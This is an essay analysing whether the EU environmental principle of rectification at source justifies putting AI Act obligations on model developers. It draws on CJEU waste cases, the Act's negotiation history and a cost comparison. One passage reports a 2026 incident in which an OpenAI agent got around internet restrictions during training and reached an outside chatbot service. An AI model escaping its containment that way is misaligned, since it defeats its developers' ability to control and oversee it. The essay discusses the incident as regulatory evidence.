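# The EU rectification-at-source principle as a basis for regulating AI model developers

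## What rectification at source means in environmental law

Rectification at source is the principle in European Union environmental law that policy should, as a priority, correct environmental damage where it originates. One of the EU's founding treaties, the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), sets it out in Article 191(2). The question for AI regulation is whether the same idea supports acting first on the company that trained a model, rather than on the companies that build products with it or use those products.

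The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, sorts these companies by role. A model developer, which the Act calls the model's "provider", trains a general-purpose AI model and places it on the market. Such a model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many systems. A system provider builds an AI system, often on another company's model, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in a professional capacity. For example, one company might train a language model, a second might use it to build a tool for sorting job applications, and a bank might use that tool to hire staff. The company that trained the model is upstream, and the bank, which is nearer to the model's use, is downstream.

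### The Treaty text

Article 191(2) of the consolidated Treaty (European Union, 2012) bases Union environmental policy on four principles: precaution, prevention, polluter pays, and the principle "that environmental damage should as a priority be rectified at source". The article does not define these principles or specify who must rectify the damage. It also covers only environmental policy, so any use of the principle for AI needs a separate argument.

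Rectification at source entered the Treaties with the Single European Act, which gave the European Community its first express powers over the environment. The Act entered into force on 1 July 1987, according to *Single European Act* in the legal database ECOLEX. The original Article 130r(2), which the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, reprinted in *Aspects of EC Environment Policy* (1990), lists prevention, rectification at source and polluter pays, but not precaution. The precautionary principle appears in Article 174(2) of the European Union's *Treaty establishing the European Community*, as amended by the Amsterdam Treaty. Rectification at source has therefore been in the Treaties longer than precaution, and it is still worded as it was in 1987.

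### One river, four questions

Suppose a factory discharges a metal compound into a river, and several towns further down draw their drinking water from it.

The precautionary principle concerns how much certainty a regulator needs before acting. Toxicologists may suspect that the compound damages kidneys but not yet have shown it. *Approaches to pollution control* (Institute for European Environmental Policy, 2012) sets out the usual understanding that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against a serious or irreversible threat. The manual's example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Early restrictions on them were precautionary because nobody was yet sure that they depleted the ozone layer. Once scientists agreed that they did, the ban became a preventive measure.

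Prevention is about timing. The regulator can demand treatment equipment before the factory opens, or it can wait until the water fails a test.

Rectification at source means acting first where the pollution originates. If a factory discharges a harmful compound into a river, a regulator could require the factory to remove it before discharge, or require every town downstream to install filters. Both options give the towns clean water, but only treatment at the factory also protects the fish in the river.

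The polluter-pays principle determines who bears the cost, which is a separate question from where to act. If the factory pays for the towns' filters, the polluter has paid but the river still carries the compound. If the state subsidises treatment at the factory, the remedy is at source but taxpayers have paid for it. The UK government's *Environmental principles policy statement* (2023) interprets the same four principles as they now stand in English law, along with a fifth on integrating environmental protection into all policy. It acknowledges that charging the consumers of a harmful product may change behaviour more than charging its producer.

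Still, a charge can push a polluter towards action at source. Bartl and Leone (2025), in *Polluters Pay and the Double Disembedding*, follow the legal scholar Nicolas de Sadeleer in giving polluter pays three functions: to keep the cost of pollution off the public, to deter pollution, and to compensate for harm already done. A Flemish tax on waste water had the deterrent function in view. As Lavrysen, in *European Environmental Law Principles in Belgian Jurisprudence*, reports, the legislature wanted the tax to make polluters limit their pollution at source, above all firms that discharged straight into rivers. A company complained that it could not deduct its spending on clean-up equipment. Belgium's constitutional court accepted that part of the design in 1992: the tax followed the pollution a firm had actually caused the year before, so a firm could lower its bill by polluting less. (The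 court did strike down a separate part of the scheme, which gave some industries temporary reductions and denied them to others without a reason.)

### Source as a place

"Source" can mean a place or a step in a chain of causes. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, took the geographic meaning in *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of Belgium* (1992), known as *Walloon Waste*. In 1987 Wallonia, the southern region of Belgium, had banned the storage and dumping of waste from abroad and from the rest of Belgium, and the European Commission sued.

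The ban was unlawful for hazardous waste because a directive already governed shipments of that waste between member states. The directive required the holder to notify the authorities, who could then object to a particular shipment. The Court held that this system did not permit a blanket ban.

The ban survived for other waste. The Court classed waste as goods, which must in principle move freely between member states. A state may restrict that movement to protect the environment, and the Belgian government had argued that an abnormal inflow of waste was endangering a region with limited capacity, which the Commission did not dispute. But a state could rely on this justification only for measures that applied to domestic and imported goods without distinction. The Commission objected that Wallonia was discriminating against waste from elsewhere, which was no more harmful than its own.

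The Court held that rectification at source requires each region or municipality to see to the collection, treatment and disposal of its own waste. Disposal should take place as near as possible to where the waste arose, in order to limit transport. On that reasoning, a tonne of rubbish from Liège differs from an identical tonne from Lille because only the first belongs in Wallonia, so a rule that treats them differently is not discriminatory. The principle therefore had a fairly narrow role in the case, which was to answer the objection that the ban was discriminatory, while environmental protection justified the ban itself.

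The judgment also suggests that "rectified" covers preventing damage as well as repairing it. The Walloon ban kept out waste that nobody had dumped yet, and the Court observed that accumulating waste endangers the environment even before it becomes a health hazard. The UK government likewise extends the principle to potential damage, although it ranks prevention ahead of rectification, and Lavrysen calls it the "Prevention at Source Principle". The European Parliament's *Environment policy*, a fact sheet for the public, reads the word more narrowly, saying that polluters must remedy damage at its point of origin once it has occurred. The wider reading is better, because the narrow one would not cover a factory that had yet to open.

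In *Walloon Waste*, the CJEU called rectification at source consistent with the principles of self-sufficiency and proximity in the Basel Convention, an international agreement on hazardous waste. Self-sufficiency means that a country or region should be able to dispose of its own waste, and proximity means that waste should go to a suitable site nearby. The Court limited both principles in *Chemische Afvalstoffen Dusseldorp BV and Others v Minister van Volkshuisvesting, Ruimtelijke Ordening* (1998). The company Dusseldorp wanted to send about 2,000 tonnes of used oil filters and related waste from the Netherlands to Germany for recovery, meaning processing that puts waste to further use. Dutch policy allowed such exports only if the foreign processing was superior, and the minister refused.

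The Court held that self-sufficiency and proximity do not apply to waste for recovery. EU legislation mentioned them only in connection with disposal because the legislature wanted recoverable waste to move freely, so that it could be processed with the best technology. The Netherlands also could not extend the two principles to recoverable waste on its own initiative in these circumstances. Its government had conceded that the German processing was comparable, nobody had shown that the journey was dangerous, and keeping a Dutch incinerator profitable was an economic aim, which cannot justify a barrier to trade.

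The CJEU decided *Dusseldorp* on those two related principles and did not rule on rectification at source itself until two years later, in *Entreprenørforeningens Affalds/Miljøsektion (FFAD) v Københavns Kommune* (2000). Copenhagen had reserved the recycling of the city's building waste for three firms, and an excluded recycler went to court. Citing *Dusseldorp*, the CJEU held that rectification at source could not justify a barrier to exporting such waste when nothing indicated a danger to health or the environment. The principle therefore supports keeping waste near its place of production only when doing so protects against some harm. The CJEU left the Danish court to determine whether the scheme actually blocked exports.

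### Source as a cause

These judgments concern where waste may go once it exists, and none of them required anyone to produce less of it. In the river example, it is more natural to read "source" causally, as the factory's outlet pipe or the process inside the factory that creates the compound.

Regulators can intervene at many points between the cause of a harm and its victims, as the Institute for European Environmental Policy shows with lead. They can monitor lead in people's blood, limit it in tap water, or set a quality standard for the rivers that supply the tap. Closer to the source, they can limit what a factory discharges, prescribe how it operates, or restrict the lead in a product such as petrol. A measurement near the victim catches lead from every source at once, but only after the lead has arrived, and somebody must then trace it back. A limit at the point of discharge avoids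 this problem, but it needs an identifiable point, which doesn't exist when fertiliser washes off many fields.

European countries argued about this choice for decades. From the 1970s, most member states wanted uniform emission limits for dangerous substances in water, with the same ceiling on discharges everywhere. The United Kingdom preferred quality standards, which fix how clean a river must be and set each factory's limit according to how much pollution its river can take. A 1976 directive set up emission limits for the most dangerous substances but, at the United Kingdom's insistence, let states use quality standards instead.

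Britain had good arguments for quality standards, and the other member states had good arguments for uniform discharge limits. Britain has short, fast rivers and a turbulent sea, and saw little reason to treat its discharges as strictly as those into the Rhine, which supplies drinking water to Germans and the Dutch. Quality standards also put the strictest controls where the environment is most vulnerable, and they take account of diffuse pollution. A factory on a small stream could comply with a uniform limit and still kill everything in the water. The other member states could answer that a uniform limit spares officials from dividing a river's capacity among its polluters, which is especially difficult when the river crosses a border. Uniform limits are also easier to enforce, because sampling one factory's discharge is easier than working out which of several factories spoiled the water,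 and they put competing manufacturers on an equal footing. For poisons that persist and build up in living things, the Institute for European Environmental Policy found it harder to justify anything less than the best available treatment.

EU law came to use both emission controls and environmental quality standards. The Water Framework Directive of 2000 requires a "combined approach", and permits for industrial plants had to impose strong emission controls while taking quality standards into account.

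The manual ties the emission-limit side of this history to the precautionary principle, under which emissions should be as low as possible even without proof of harm. Other bodies expressly link the causal reading to rectification at source. The UK government describes the principle as addressing damage at its origin to avoid having to remedy the effects later. Scottish Environment LINK, a coalition of campaigning groups, argues that it favours cleaner processes and products and helps authorities to trace damage back to the polluter. These readings are sensible, and the Flemish legislature used "at source" in the same sense. However, they lack the authority of a CJEU judgment, and the waste cases do not supply it. An argument about AI needs the causal reading because it concerns who shaped a model, and hardly ever where they did so.

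### What "as a priority" leaves open

On either reading, the principle ranks measures without excluding the lower-ranked ones. Among the waste cases, the CJEU's *Commission of the European Communities v Federal Republic of Germany* (1995) comes closest to discussing this. German law required German waste to be disposed of in Germany, with exceptions that allowed exports. When the Commission challenged the rule, the German government replied that domestic disposal was "a priority and not a prohibition", pointing to the large volumes of waste that left the country. The Court agreed that the rule was not an absolute export ban and found its objective in line with rectification at source. The quoted phrase was Germany's description of its own rule, so the judgment doesn't define the Treaty's words, but it does show that a preference with exceptions is compatible with the principle.

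UK government guidance turns the ranking into a procedure. Officials identify the damage, find its source, and compare the feasibility, costs and benefits of a remedy at source with those of the other options. They should pursue the remedy at source where it is proportionate. Where it is impossible, they should consider containing or limiting the harm. The guidance has no force in the EU, but Article 191(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly requires the Union to take account of the available scientific data and the potential benefits and costs of acting or not acting when it prepares environmental policy.

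In the river example, the principle gives priority to treatment at the factory. If the factory can remove nine tenths of the compound cheaply but the rest only at ruinous cost, filters at the waterworks can deal with the remainder. If half of the compound seeps out of old mine workings along the valley, the towns will need filters whatever the factory does. A regulator who considered only the filters, and not what the factory could do, would be ignoring the priority. Article 191 does not specify how much more expensive treatment at the factory must be before a regulator may pass over it.

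## Whether the principle can apply to AI

Someone who applies rectification at source to AI could be making any of three claims. The strongest is that Article 191(2) obliges the EU legislature to act first on model developers. A more modest claim is that courts and regulators should use the principle to interpret the AI Act where its text allows more than one reading. The weakest is that the principle is a sensible way to deal with pollution, which AI policy could copy. The first two claims depend on the Treaty and the case law, while the third depends only on whether the harms of AI resemble pollution closely enough.

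### Does it bind the legislature?

Article 191(2) does not cover a biased hiring tool, because the tool does not pollute anything. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 4 March 2015* (*Fipa*) shows that even for pollution, the article has less legal effect than its wording might suggest.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, two companies in the Montedison group made insecticides and herbicides on a site in Tuscany and left the ground seriously contaminated. An electronics seller, an estate agency and a boat repairer later acquired parts of the site. The Italian authorities ordered them to build a barrier to protect the groundwater, although they had not caused the pollution. The owners went to court and won, and the authorities appealed. Italian law let the authorities bill an innocent owner for a clean-up, up to the value of the land, but did not let them order the owner to carry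 it out. Italy's Council of State asked the CJEU whether the principles in Article 191(2), including rectification at source, ruled out such a law.

The CJEU held that Article 191(2) only defines the EU's general environmental objectives. Under Article 192, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, decide how to achieve them. Private parties therefore cannot use Article 191(2) by itself to set aside a national law where no EU environmental legislation covers the situation. An authority also cannot use it to order preventive or remedial measures without a basis in national law. The Court mentioned only the polluter-pays principle, but its reasoning depends on whom the article addresses, so it should hold for rectification at source too. A regulator could not cite Article 191(2) as its authority to make a developer retrain a model, even if the harm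 were environmental.

In *Preliminary Reference on Environmental Liability and the Polluter Pays Principle*, a case note on *Fipa*, de Sadeleer (2015) writes that the principles bind the EU's own institutions. He reports that most academics agree, though a few, such as Ludwig Krämer, do not. On the majority view, a court can review an EU environmental measure for compliance with the principles.

That review is lenient. The CJEU's *Safety Hi-Tech Srl v S. & T. Srl* (1998) concerned a 1994 regulation to protect the ozone layer, which banned the use of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) for fire-fighting. The regulation restricted the production and sale of halons, which deplete ozone far more, but did not ban their use. A company whose customer had refused a delivery of HCFCs argued that the ban breached Article 130r, the predecessor of Article 191.

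The Court agreed that the legislature must respect the objectives, principles and criteria in that article. Because some of them must be balanced against each other and applying them is complex, the Court asked only whether the legislature had made "a manifest error of appraisal". It found none, because water, powder and inert gases could replace HCFCs, while halons had very low toxicity and put out fires in small spaces better than anything else. The Court added that a "high level of protection" does not have to be the highest that is technically possible.

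The seller in *Safety Hi-Tech* did not rely on the rectification-at-source principle, but the same test would presumably apply to that principle. A legislature would probably pass that test if it considered a remedy at source and chose a different one for a defensible reason.

The AI Act is even further from the principle because it is not environmental legislation. The European Commission based its 2021 proposal on Articles 16 and 114 TFEU (Smuha, 2021, *Beyond the individual*), and the final Act has the same two bases. Article 16 covers the protection of personal data, and Article 114 lets the EU harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. Article 191(2) does not govern laws made under those powers, so a company could not have the Act annulled for placing too few duties upstream.

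### Does it guide interpretation?

A principle that creates no duties of its own can still affect how courts read legislation. De Sadeleer explains that once a directive or regulation enshrines one of the Treaty's environmental principles, member states must take that principle into account when interpreting the relevant provisions. In *Fipa*, the polluter-pays principle could apply only to the extent that the 2004 Environmental Liability Directive implemented it.

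The rectification-at-source principle could guide how the AI Act is interpreted if the Act itself adopted it, or if it were a general principle of EU law that applies outside environmental policy. The precautionary principle has become such a general principle.

The clearest statement of the reasoning is in *Artegodan* (2002, reproduced on BAILII), a judgment of the Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court. The Commission had ordered several anti-obesity drugs withdrawn from the market. The court annulled the decisions because the Commission had no power to make them. It then explained why they would have been unlawful even if the Commission had had that power, and its account of precaution is part of that explanation.

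The court acknowledged that the Treaty mentioned precaution only under environmental policy. However, the Treaty sought a high level of protection for health and consumers as well as the environment. Article 6 of the EC Treaty required the institutions to integrate environmental protection into all their policies, and Article 152(1) did the same for health. The institutions were thus responsible for health, safety and the environment in everything they did. The court concluded from this that precaution was a general principle of Community law. The principle requires authorities to act against specific potential risks to health, safety and the environment, and to put those interests ahead of economic ones.

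Other judgments support *Artegodan*. The court cited earlier ones that had allowed the institutions to act on a health risk before its seriousness was fully apparent. *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the same court's case law, describes two further judgments, on antibiotics in animal feed, that applied precaution to health measures within agricultural policy. The national governments took a similar view. A Council text published by Agence Europe describes precaution as applicable to human, animal and plant health, and suggests examining whether to write it into other parts of the Treaty.

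Article 11 TFEU, formerly Article 6 of the EC Treaty, requires the EU to integrate environmental protection into all its policies, but that duty alone does not make the environmental principles apply to the whole AI Act. *The Environmental Challenges of AI in EU Law* (2022) treats Article 11 as binding on the EU's institutions, and on member states when they implement EU policies. Article 11 can require a legislature to consider the electricity that AI consumes, but it does not turn discrimination or fraud into environmental damage. The argument in *Artegodan* relied on Article 6 but also needed the Treaty's separate provisions on health and consumers.

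Article 11 is also hard to enforce. *The Environmental Challenges of AI in EU Law* points out that the CJEU gives the legislature wide discretion even within environmental policy, and suggests that this discretion may be wider in other fields. The Treaty now has several similar clauses for other aims, so the legislature has to accommodate many interests besides the environment.

A supporter could still argue that a court can extend rectification at source in the way that *Artegodan* extended precaution. The AI Act also aims at a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and on this argument acting at source is the best way to achieve it.

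However, precaution follows from a high level of protection much more directly than rectification at source does. An authority that always had to wait for proof would often act too late, whatever the type of harm. Rectification at source gives priority to one point of intervention, but a high level of protection may call for a different one. With a medicine, for example, a doctor who checks what else the patient is taking may prevent more harm than a manufacturer who reformulates the drug. *Artegodan* concerns precaution alone, and the CJEU's main judgments on rectification at source, described in the previous section, all concern waste. Those judgments don't rule out extending the principle, but they provide little support for it.

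That leaves the possibility that AI rules themselves take up the principle. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary document that helps model developers show they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, drafted by working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, deals with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission says developers of such models can rely on the chapter to comply with their obligations.

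The chapter opens with ten recitals setting out its guiding ideas. One recognises "the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a full assessment of a systemic risk. It concludes that developers should extrapolate from current rates of adoption and research when identifying such risks. None of the recitals mentions rectification at source.

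The recital on "lifecycle management" comes closest in substance to the principle. Under it, developers should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. It cites recitals 114 and 115 of the AI Act for this, not the Treaty. The chapter covers only the developers of these models, so it does not rank them against system providers or deployers. Following the Code is also not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act, which limits how far anyone could rely on the Code's recitals in court.

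### AI's own energy and water use

Article 191(2) applies most directly where AI damages the environment in the ordinary sense. Large models need computing centres that use a lot of electricity and often water for cooling, and discarded hardware becomes electronic waste. *The Environmental Challenges of AI in EU Law* criticised the Commission's 2021 proposal for including no commitment to avoid environmental harm in its mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems, and for leaving sustainability largely to voluntary codes of conduct.

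If the EU regulated data centres under its environmental powers, rectification at source would apply to them as it does to factories. The source would then be the data centre or the power station that supplies it, and the model developer may run neither. Training uses energy, but so does every later use of the model, often in a data centre that another company runs. Such a law would also not cover what the model produces, which is the main concern of people who want to impose duties on developers.

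### Is it a useful analogy?

An idea from environmental law can be borrowed without a court's approval. Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, borrows from environmental law to address what she calls societal harm. If the police use a facial recognition system that works badly for people of colour, it may harm a particular person and, when such harms add up, a group of people. It also harms the interest that everyone, including people the system never scans, has in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

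Individual lawsuits protect that shared interest poorly. The people affected may not know that a system was involved, or may have suffered too little harm to justify the cost of suing. Some may have consented to the use of their data, even though the consequences fall on others.

Environmental law faced much the same problem. Pollution can take years to show its effects, and one discharge may be fairly harmless while thousands are not. Smuha finds the same delay and accumulation in AI's societal harms. She also describes the many contributors to these harms: companies whose components interact within one system, staff within the organisation that uses it, and networks of organisations that use similar systems. It may be practically impossible to identify the cause, and there may not be a single one.

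The main difference Smuha acknowledges is that AI's societal harms are harder to measure than environmental harms. Inspectors can test river water after an oil spill, but they have no comparable test for this kind of harm. She suggests breaking societal interests such as the rule of law into more concrete elements, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index.

This difference matters for rectification at source because regulators must first find the source. Under the directive at issue in *Fipa*, an authority must establish a causal link between an operator's activity and "concrete and quantifiable damage". De Sadeleer notes that the CJEU has let authorities presume the link from plausible evidence, such as a match between the pollutants in the soil and the substances that a nearby plant used. A regulator who suspects that AI has weakened public trust in the courts has no such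 physical evidence to test.

The difficulty of tracing harm could itself be a reason to act upstream. A rule on how developers train and test their models, like a limit on a factory's discharge, does not require anyone to trace the harm back afterwards. This argument is reasonable, but such a rule still needs something measurable in the model that predicts the harm.

Smuha herself borrows other things. She proposes three mechanisms:

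- public oversight, including mandatory impact assessments that the authors must publish and on which the public can comment;
- independent monitoring of AI's effects on society, on the model of the European Environment Agency;
- rights to obtain information, take part in public decisions and challenge them in court, without having to prove individual harm.

None of these gives priority to the upstream company. Smuha would place obligations on both developers and deployers, and in her main example the deployer, a public administration planning to use an AI system, carries out the impact assessment. Her article does not mention rectification at source, precaution or polluter pays. It supports learning from environmental law, but anyone borrowing this particular principle has to make that case separately. Smuha also cautions that the analogy between the two kinds of harm does not always hold.

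By her account, the first EU environmental measures, adopted before the Single European Act, relied on the EU's general power over the internal market because differing national standards obstructed trade. The AI Act's basis in Article 114, also an internal market power, therefore does not rule out a similar development in AI law. But the member states had to amend the Treaties to establish rectification at source as a principle of environmental law. They have made no such amendment for AI, so a legislature may follow the analogy if it finds it persuasive, and a later one may drop it.

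## The argument for placing duties on model developers

A legislature that wanted to apply rectification at source to AI would have to accept an argument with four steps:

1. Some of the harms that AI systems cause originate in the model.
2. Correcting those harms in the model works better than correcting them in each application.
3. The model developer is best able to make the correction.
4. The law should therefore place duties on model developers first.

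Campaigners defended all four claims while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, but seldom together, so the sequence given here is a reconstruction. Two organisations came close to the Treaty's language. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, Brakel and Uuk referred to harms "mitigated at source" in *FLI Position Paper* (July 2023). In November, the institute wrote in *Protect the EU AI Act* that "Controls begin upstream, not downstream". The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, had argued in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a briefing on the draft law, that some risks need attention "upstream", during design and early development.

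None of these advocates cited Article 191(2). "At source" is ordinary English, so the shared wording may well be a coincidence. Someone else in such a large debate may have cited the article, but these groups' case does not depend on it.

The July paper also used "at source" in a narrower sense than the phrase suggests. Brakel and Uuk applied it to "know-your-customer" checks, which are common in financial markets. A developer would ask each business customer how it intended to use and modify the model, and would keep checking afterwards. If the developer found a risk, it could ask the customer to change course or cut off access. These checks address how customers use the model and don't change the model itself.

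### The dispute of 2022 and 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal focused on the companies that build AI systems for high-risk uses. Kutterer (2024) recounts in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that firms supplying them with pre-trained models only had to cooperate. The Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models, such as image classifiers.

The Council's position of December 2022 extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, but a developer could avoid them by excluding high-risk uses in its terms. Parliament went much further in June 2023. It wanted developers of "foundation models", then the usual name for general-purpose AI models, to test the models and reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts.

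By November the disagreement had brought the talks to a halt. France, Germany and Italy then circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), arguing that the Act should regulate the application of AI and "not the technology as such". They proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing what the model can do, where it fails, and what studies of its biases and security have found. There would be no penalties at first. According to *EU AI Act* (2023), a Reuters report published by Euronews, the three governments' agreement was expected to speed up the negotiations. On 8 December negotiators reached a deal that placed binding duties on model developers.

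### Harms that start in the model

A company that builds on a model inherits what the model learned from its training data. The Future of Life Institute argued that biased training data will make discriminatory outputs more common whatever product developers do. In *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that a problem in a foundation model can quickly reach every application built on it. For instance, if a model has learned to rate foreign-sounding names lower, a recruiter and a letting agency that use it could both discriminate without choosing to.

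Opponents replied that harm depends on use. Some compared AI models to a hammer, because nothing in a hammer's design can stop someone from hitting another person with it. Italy, France and Germany also argued that the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems.

The Future of Life Institute answered that gun-rights advocates argue in the same way, and that restrictions on developing and distributing a technology can make it less deadly even in the wrong hands. That is true, but it shows only that rules on a product can reduce harm, not that the harm originates in the product. A better answer is that some hammers are badly made. If the head flies off during an ordinary swing, the manufacturer is at fault, not the carpenter. The hammer objection is therefore fairly strong against blaming developers for deliberate misuse, but weak where a model fails in normal use.

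Google opposed most of the proposed rules for models, yet its paper supports the claim that some harms originate in the model. *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) presents a thought experiment in which two developers train models with the same amount of computation, but only one checks its data for bias and errors and tests its model continually. The example shows, as Google intended, that computation is a poor measure of risk. It also shows that a developer's choices can affect a model's safety before anyone builds an application. Google wrote that harmful capabilities drive risk, but that a less capable model can be more dangerous in a sensitive setting.

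The claim covers only some harms. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that new problems can appear when a company puts a model into a complex environment such as a hospital or school.

The hammer comparison also depends on the tool doing nothing until a customer picks it up. But in September 2026, an AI agent at OpenAI got around the company's internet restrictions during a training run and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

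The research model was still in training, and no outside company was using it. Its deployer, if it had one, was OpenAI itself, so duties on downstream companies would have had no effect. The incident is good evidence that some hazards arise before release, but it has little bearing on biased hiring tools. Part of the fault also lay in the training environment, which failed to contain the model.

### One repair or five hundred

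Even where a flaw starts in the model, the model may not be the best place to fix it. In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (2022), Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, pointed out that one language model might be used to search legal documents, write advertisements, grade essays or detect abusive comments. The developer can improve the model in general but cannot guarantee that it will be accurate and unbiased in each of these uses. Good design also cannot settle whether a particular application should exist.

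This is a serious objection to relying on developers alone, but a weaker objection to the claim that a shared flaw is best corrected once. The advocates did not deny that context matters, and the Future of Life Institute accepted that downstream companies would have to deal with the risks of their own uses.

To compare the two approaches with invented figures, suppose that 500 applications share a flaw in one model. The developer can fix it for €2 million, or each application's provider can work around it for €20,000, a total of €10 million. Some providers will probably do nothing, because they haven't noticed the flaw or can't afford the work. If 50 do nothing, the other 450 spend €9 million and the flaw remains in 50 products.

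Now suppose that a hazard appears in only five of the 500 applications. For example, the model may be able to infer a writer's age, which is harmless in most products but can lead to discrimination in hiring. Fixing those five applications costs €100,000. If removing the ability from the model again costs €2 million, acting at source is twenty times as expensive, and it may spoil a useful feature for the other 495.

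Let F be the cost of the fix in the model, n the number of affected applications, and c the cost of fixing one of them. If both remedies work equally well, acting at source is cheaper when

F < n × c.

With these figures, the two approaches cost the same at 100 applications. Flaws that persist downstream strengthen the case for placing duties on the developer, because the harm they cause is also added to the right-hand side.

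The left-hand side also omits the disruption that changing a model can cause to products that rely on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute quoted Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, who said that products tuned to one version of OpenAI's models could suddenly break when OpenAI changed them. If every application needed €5,000 of retesting after the developer's fix, again an invented figure, the cost of acting at source for the flaw that all 500 share would rise from €2 million to €4.5 million, still less than half of €10 million. The cost for the hiring hazard would rise by the same amount, and most of the increase would fall on companies that never had the problem.

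A developer must also find out about a flaw before it can fix it. If 500 companies each receive a few odd complaints, nobody may see the pattern. Brakel and Uuk therefore wanted deployers to report failures to the developer, much as software users submit bug reports. Correction at source would depend quite heavily on those reports.

### Who is able to make the repair

Brakel and Uuk argued that most responsibility should fall on the builders of general-purpose systems because they have the money and knowledge to comply. In a 2022 briefing, Mozilla more cautiously proposed giving each duty to whoever is best placed to meet it, and illustrated this with a hypothetical recruitment case.

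Company A asks job applicants for writing samples and wants a language model to summarise them. It rents access to a model from company B and trains it further on samples from earlier applicants. Company A cannot document the data that B originally used, and it may know nothing about the model's architecture. Company B does not know how A will use the summaries and has never seen A's additional data, so it cannot test the finished tool properly or plan how A's staff should supervise it.

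Mozilla concluded that the model developer and the downstream company should share responsibility. The developer would meet every requirement it could, undergo a formal assessment and pass on the information that the downstream company needs. The downstream company would test the tool in realistic conditions and make sure that people oversee it. This position is weaker than placing every duty on developers first, but more convincing, because it puts developers first only for what they control.

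Engler proposed a different solution, which was to give customers control of the models. Developers usually keep a model on their own servers and let customers send it queries. A customer then cannot examine the model's internal workings, and because it pays by the amount of data it sends, it has a reason to test less. Engler would have required any developer selling into a high-risk field, such as hiring or medicine, to hand over the model itself, with documentation of its training. The customer could then test the model, remove parts of it or alter it in almost any other way. The law could apply all its requirements to the customer, which would have everything it needed to meet them.

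The handover proposal shows that the developer's advantage comes partly from how it chooses to sell its product. The proposal is attractive for a hazard in a single application, because the company that understands the context also gets the means to act. It helps much less with a shared flaw, because a customer that has the model may still lack the staff, data and computing power to repair it. The Mozilla Foundation warned in 2023 that small firms might be unable to fix flaws in the models they build on. Even if all 500 customers in the example could fix the flaw, each would have to make the same repair.

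Engler also wrote that the proposal would do nothing about people who use models to produce fake pornography, harassment or disinformation, and would probably make those harms "mildly worse", since more people would hold copies. He thought no intervention in the model could prevent these harms, and looked to measures such as content moderation on platforms. If he was right, these harms are also a poor argument for placing duties on developers. But prevention is a high standard, and a safeguard that stops most casual misuse may be worth requiring even if it fails against a determined expert.

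Mozilla's 2022 briefing would have let anyone adapting an open-source model take on the provider's duties when the model was not a commercial service, because the adapter already has access to the model and to much of the information needed to comply. The Ada Lovelace Institute disagreed and wanted the same rules for foundation models however their developers released them.

### Why the law should require it

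Even if a developer is the best party to correct a flaw, it may not need a law to make it do so. The disagreement with Italy, France and Germany was about the need for a law, since they also expected developers to examine their models and report what they found. The Future of Life Institute accused the three countries of wanting to exempt foundation models "from regulation entirely". That overstates their position, because the model cards would have been compulsory, a public body could have checked them, and penalties could have followed later.

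Those penalties, however, could have come only after an observation period, repeated and uncorrected breaches, and then an impact assessment. They also concerned breaches of transparency requirements, so a developer that published an accurate card describing a serious flaw could have left the flaw in place without risking a penalty.

The Future of Life Institute made a good argument that developers have less reason to spend money removing a flaw if the law makes application companies responsible for it. The institute also doubted that voluntary promises would last, citing the decision by X, formerly Twitter, to leave the EU's code of practice on disinformation. Developers have commercial reasons to fix a model that customers complain about, but those reasons are weaker when customers have few alternatives or when the people harmed, such as rejected job applicants, are not customers.

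In *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, proposed three tiers of duties for developers, in proportion to risk. About ten developers of the most advanced models would have to meet the full set of requirements. About fourteen developers of other general-purpose models, six of them also in the top group, would have fewer requirements for those models. More than 400 companies offering generative AI systems would have fewer still. The Future Society proposed sorting models by how general their abilities were, using the amount of computation in training as a rough guide until a better measure was available.

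Google objected that overlapping tiers would confuse everyone and that new techniques let developers get the same performance from less computation. It preferred to test what models can do, much as crash tests assess cars. It wanted to limit binding rules on general-purpose AI to high-risk applications, with a separate code of practice for the most advanced models. Its criticism of computation as a measure was sound, and Kutterer also expected any computation threshold to become less useful over time. But this criticism concerns how to select the developers, and a regulator could use Google's tests to do that and still make the duties binding.

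In the last weeks of negotiation, the Mozilla Foundation supported tiers and binding duties for developers but suggested, as a compromise, that a small company or non-profit releasing an advanced open-source model could apply for a waiver from some duties. Tiers and waivers would ease much of the concern about burdening start-ups. They also fit the rest of the argument, since a single repair saves the most work when the model is widely used.

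In September 2026, during its pause, OpenAI itself wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI did not specify there whether the requirement would come from law or from the company's own policy. It also acknowledged that it would be hard to make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Only the developer could write them, because its customers have nothing to deploy at that stage.

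## How the AI Act divides duties, and who counts as the source

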